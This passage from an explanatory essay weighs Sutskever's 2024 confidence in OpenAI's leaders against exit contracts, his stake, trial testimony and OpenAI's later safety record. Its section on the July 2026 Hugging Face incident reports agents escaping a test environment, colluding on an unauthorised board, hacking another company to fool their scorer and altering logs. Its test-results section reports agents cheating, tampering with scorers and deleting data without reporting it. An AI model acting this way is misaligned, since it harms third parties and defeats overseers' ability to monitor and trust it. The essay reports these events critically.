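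On 18 May, Altman replied to the first article, writing on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduced the message. Vox then found that on 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents, which contained the clauses. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier.

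Within days of Sutskever's endorsement, Altman faced a new dispute about his honesty, over whether he had known about the exit terms in a document he signed. His signature makes him responsible for the clauses but doesn't prove he knew about them, because a chief executive can sign a long legal document without reading it. Some former employees did not believe he was unaware of them. Twelve of them asked in April 2025 to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, and one, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about what he knew, according to Fortune (2025).

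OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May to say it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this freed "a majority" of them from the ban on criticism. According to a company statement quoted by Quartz, the exception was anyone whose clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a later post, noted that few people had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them.

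No public evidence shows that Sutskever signed such an agreement, or even that OpenAI sent him one. He kept his shares, but that doesn't show whether he signed, since OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's. If he did receive the standard papers, he may not have signed them by 14 May, because the 60 days would barely have begun. As a co-founder, he might also have negotiated his own terms, perhaps mutual ones, in which case the release on 23 May would not have covered him. Altman's affectionate message about him could equally reflect such a deal or ordinary good manners.

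The contracts could have influenced him even if he had not signed them. Vox reported that the incorporation documents gave OpenAI "absolute discretion" over who could sell equity in tender offers, so any former employee with a large holding had a reason to stay on good terms with the company. OpenAI said that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

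The contracts are a poor explanation of why Sutskever predicted success, because a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism but does not require praise. He could have complied just as well by thanking everyone and leaving out the forecast. The contracts also did not silence everybody. Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities that same week, six days before the company released anyone, and Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left earlier that spring. The contracts are, however, a good reason to read nothing into Sutskever's silence about safety problems.

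### His shares and his lawyers

Sutskever had far more money at stake than most people who left OpenAI, though Musk's lawyers had to work to find out how much. At the October 2025 deposition, Molo asked what Sutskever's equity had been worth when the board fired Altman and when Sutskever left the company. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, told him not to give a figure, and he didn't. He confirmed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that its value had risen since his departure.

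A federal court in California then rejected his argument that the figure was private and ordered him to answer and to hand over the Brockman memo, according to Hemmadi's (2025) *Court in Musk suit orders Sutskever to disclose OpenAI stake*. Sutskever called the order "clearly erroneous", and Musk's side asked the court to begin contempt proceedings against him. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson declined because the order had set no firm deadline, but gave Sutskever until 5 November to complete a second session, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*.

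At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever said his OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025, Reuters reported. That made him one of OpenAI's largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026), though Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion.

He has not said publicly what his stake was worth when he wrote the post. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* put the for-profit company's value at $850 billion, so the $7 billion stake he later disclosed is about 0.8% of it. The same share of OpenAI's May 2024 value of some $80 billion would be roughly $660 million. This is a crude estimate, because new investors have probably diluted his share since then and, as The Next Web's *Ilya Sutskever discloses $7bn OpenAI stake during Musk-OpenAI litigation* pointed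 out, the court filings do not disclose what kind of equity he holds. Still, he very probably had hundreds of millions of dollars in a company whose value depended partly on public trust in its leaders.

He also believed OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers. When asked why in the deposition, he said, "Because I don't know who else it would be." He had received no bills. He denied that anyone at OpenAI had told him to hire these lawyers, and said he had not discussed the lawsuit with anyone there. Companies often cover the legal costs of former directors, so the arrangement is not suspicious in itself. Agnolucci did not obviously favour OpenAI, and at one point threatened to shut down its lawyer's questions about the memo.

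With that much money in OpenAI, Sutskever had a reason to endorse its leaders whether or not he trusted them, so his praise is weak evidence that he did. The same stake makes his damaging testimony more credible, because as a shareholder he had nothing to gain from it unless he had another motive. When he told a jury that Altman had shown a pattern of lying, he was helping Musk, who wanted Altman removed and $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

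He did have one possible motive, since he runs a competitor, SSI. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion by August 2026 and might soon show its first product. He was also answering under oath about a memo that Musk's lawyers had in front of them, so he could not safely have denied writing it. For both reasons, he deserves only some credit for testifying against his own interest. Some of his other testimony helped OpenAI and should again be discounted. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that there had been a consensus to pay for computing power by becoming a for-profit, and that Musk's push for a controlling stake in the early years "just felt aggressive to me". Musk's lawyers asked to treat him as a hostile witness because of his shares. The judge refused, but gave both sides extra leeway in questioning him.

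It is less clear how much money influenced him. He had turned down an offer of $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss the chief executive of a company in which he owned a valuable stake, and he testified that over the following weekend he was "not concerned" about losing his equity. This is his own account, but the vote supports it, because someone who cared mainly about the share price would have kept Altman in place.

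### A later loss of confidence

If Sutskever trusted OpenAI's leaders in May 2024 and stopped trusting them afterwards, he was honest both in the post and on the witness stand. He would have had reasons to change his mind. Within ten days of the post, OpenAI closed the team he had built and Vox exposed the exit contracts. If the Journal's account is correct, the leaders also asked him to come back and then withdrew the offer. Murati, one of the four people he had named, left that September.

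The timing of his complaints counts against this explanation. They concern 2023 and earlier, so he would have had to regain his trust in Altman by May 2024 and then lose it again. He has not described either change in any published testimony. He also said in June, after the team had closed and the contracts had become public, that he and Altman were on good terms, so those events had not led to an open break.

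Outside court, he has since talked mostly about his own company. In July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from people at AI companies asking the US government to support ways of slowing automated AI development. He was clearly worried by then about how fast the field was moving. But Simon Willison noted that Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor at OpenAI, also signed the letter, so Sutskever's signature is not evidence that he had lost confidence in OpenAI in particular.

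## How the prediction has fared at OpenAI since 2024

OpenAI's record since May 2024 helps to judge Sutskever's forecast that the company would build safe and beneficial AGI, but it doesn't show whether he believed it. He could have written the forecast purely out of politeness and still turn out to be right, or have meant it and been wrong.

The forecast is hard to score. Sutskever gave no date, so no missed deadline can prove it wrong, and no probability, so "confident" could mean 70% or 99%. He also did not define AGI. At the 2026 trial, Musk described it as AI "as smart as any human", according to ABC7 News. A looser definition might already cover OpenAI's best models, which now carry out research projects. Those models' misbehaviour in 2026 is direct evidence against the forecast if they count as AGI, but only a warning if AGI is still to come.

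"Safe" could mean that no catastrophe happens, that the system reliably does what its makers intend, or that it doesn't harm ordinary users. A company could avoid catastrophe for years while its models regularly did things nobody asked for.

The forecast would clearly come true if OpenAI built a system that nearly everyone accepted as AGI and kept it under control for years, to most people's benefit. It would clearly fail if that system did great harm, or if OpenAI never built one. Neither has happened. For now, one can judge the forecast only by whether OpenAI is getting better at controlling its models as they grow more capable, and whether its leaders behave in ways that make a good outcome more likely.

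### Who still runs OpenAI

Sutskever tied his confidence to four people, and three of them still held their posts in early December 2026: Altman as chief executive, Brockman as president and Pachocki as chief scientist. Murati, the chief technology officer, had left in September 2024, four months after the post. It seems too strict to say that the forecast lapsed then, before anyone could test it, since few readers would have taken his confidence to depend on her.

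Brockman has become much more powerful. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported in July that he would oversee the ChatGPT business. By late August, Parekh's *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (2026) described him as running the company day to day while Altman remained chief executive. Brad Lightcap and the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, were also leaving. According to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*, Brockman told Dresser that her time at OpenAI was ending.

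After these changes, someone who shared the concerns in Sutskever's 2023 memos would have had less reason for confidence in late 2026 than in May 2024. Murati, who had supplied most of his evidence and checked Altman's claim about GPT-4 Turbo, has left. Brockman, the subject of the second memo, has gained authority, though this is weak evidence because nobody outside the case knows what that memo accused him of.

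### Pachocki's warnings

Pachocki, whose leadership Sutskever had called excellent, does not take a safe result for granted. In *An Alien Mind*, published in September 2026, Pachocki (2026) recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". He called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, Constantin (2026) summarized him as arguing that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. She also noted that on the same day OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday.

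OpenAI's chief scientist was blunter in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026) summarised in December. He said that unchecked development could produce systems that are smarter than people and that people cannot really control, and that the industry needed to agree on a stopping point. He thought the industry could be heading for disaster without cooperation, but that a company slowing down alone would hand control of the technology to whoever kept going.

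If Pachocki is right, good leadership at OpenAI is not enough, because the outcome also depends on what its rivals do. Sutskever's post did not include that condition. Still, it is good for a chief scientist to be worried and to say so in public, and Pachocki has also acted on his warning. He proposed that labs compare their progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI published its own scores.

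But Brockman and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that has campaigned against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. By the autumn of 2026 he was reportedly withdrawing his support after a backlash (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, citing the New York Times). He could oppose particular regulations and still want the labs to coordinate, but a coordinated slowdown would probably need governments to enforce it.

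### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious evidence against the forecast comes from July 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later released, and another was a more capable research prototype.

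Forlini (2026) summarised the investigations in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, found that about 1,200 agents (running copies of the models) had exchanged messages on an improvised board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. They had already found a way to produce answers to the test without solving the problems properly, and the attack was mostly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also altered records of their actions.

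OpenAI did not find out until a week after the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Sutskever's old team had worried about supervising AI much smarter than people. These agents were probably not much smarter than the people running the test, and OpenAI still failed to supervise them. The damage was limited, and OpenAI says it has found nothing else as severe in its review. But the agents pursued a goal nobody had wanted them to have, and hid what they were doing. If a far more capable system behaved the same way, the prediction would be wrong.

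OpenAI's response was better than its monitoring. It shut down the prototype, tightened its controls even though this slowed research, and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. METR called this an excellent precedent. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments, which makes it harder to blame Altman and his colleagues in particular. But it doesn't make Sutskever's prediction more accurate, because he said that OpenAI's AGI would be safe, not just as safe as anyone else's.

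### How the models do in tests

Newer OpenAI models did well in an outside test of how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models, and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1%. Anthropic's best models cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst performer, in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

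According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. It counts a run as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

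These results support the forecast, because the test measures much the same fault that led to the Hugging Face attack. But Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and chairs its safety and security committee. That doesn't make the scores wrong, but they would be stronger evidence from a tester with no such link. OpenAI's own tests also support the forecast. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had taken part in the attack, so it was a low standard for comparison.

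These numbers are limited evidence. A model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what can be concluded from its alignment results. Testers can also miss cheating, so UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the rates from its own automated monitor as lower bounds. And OpenAI found that the July agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a great deal of time to work on it, so an average over everyday tasks may be a poor guide to the conditions that matter most.

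Even a perfect score would not settle the hardest part of the forecast. People can still review what today's agents did and decide whether it was cheating, but they might not be able to tell when AI is much more capable than its testers.

### Safety staff, delays and dismissals

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024. Kolter said at the trial that other teams had taken over some of its research and that about 200 people worked on safety. According to Lopatto and Field's live blog of the trial (2026), the teams he named cover guardrails and evaluations, dangerous capabilities, alignment, the rules for how models should behave, and investigations.

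Kolter's figure of 200 people can't fairly be compared with the roughly 25 on the Superalignment team when it closed, because most of the teams on his list do work that other groups were already doing in 2024. The figure also doesn't measure how much computing power these people get, which was Leike's complaint.

Kolter's stronger evidence was his testimony that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release. In May 2024 Altman and Brockman had written that it was fine if safety pushed back release dates, and Kolter's testimony is a sign that someone at OpenAI has acted on this. In the exchange Lopatto and Field reported, he did not say which models these were or how long the delays lasted.

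Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had a less favourable view. She joined OpenAI's AGI readiness team in 2021 and left in 2024 after the company disbanded it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She testified that OpenAI's push to get products to market had compromised its commitment to safety. Campbell saw the change from inside, but only until 2024. Kolter knows the later period better, but as a director he has a reason to defend it.

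In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak said the company had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

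OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company must be able to protect secrets, and a well-meaning researcher can share too much. But METR had just investigated OpenAI's worst safety failure, and other employees may well conclude that being frank with outside investigators is risky. The three researchers said they feared this.

They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company, and five weeks later it began to do so. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring on site. This counts in OpenAI's favour and is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company wanted to keep METR out. How much it counts will depend on what the assessors are allowed to publish when they find something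 embarrassing.

### Lawsuits over harm to users

Sutskever also predicted that AGI would be beneficial, but several governments say that ChatGPT already harms people. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the main charge is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also cite an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as part of a façade of safety, which brings Leike's earlier complaint before the courts.

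OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide rules, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June. California followed in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

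These are allegations, and they carry less weight than the number of states suggests. The eight states share the same lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so the suits are closer to one case than eight. The suits also cover only harms, and a product with a very large number of users could injure some of them badly and still do more good than harm overall. The suits would matter more to the forecast if they produced evidence that OpenAI's leaders knew about particular dangers and hid them, because Sutskever had asked readers to trust those leaders.

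### Altman and the new board

The memo mainly accused Altman of lying, so the forecast looks better if he has been honest since. Bret Taylor, who joined the board when Altman returned, called him "forthright" at the trial. His time on the board makes him one of the few witnesses who could speak from experience about the two years after the farewell post.

Taylor chairs the company Musk was suing, and he had known Altman for a long time. More importantly, Taylor could be sincere and still not know about a false statement, because directors can't easily notice one that nobody checks. Murati caught the discrepancy over GPT-4 Turbo only because she checked, and the former directors learned by chance that Altman owned the startup fund.

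Musk's lawyers had every reason to find a newer example. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that they attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner and with older criticism from his business career. This suggests that they had little from the period since. They also raised OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman holds a stake, including the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, whose board he chaired until recently. A board can manage such conflicts if he discloses them.
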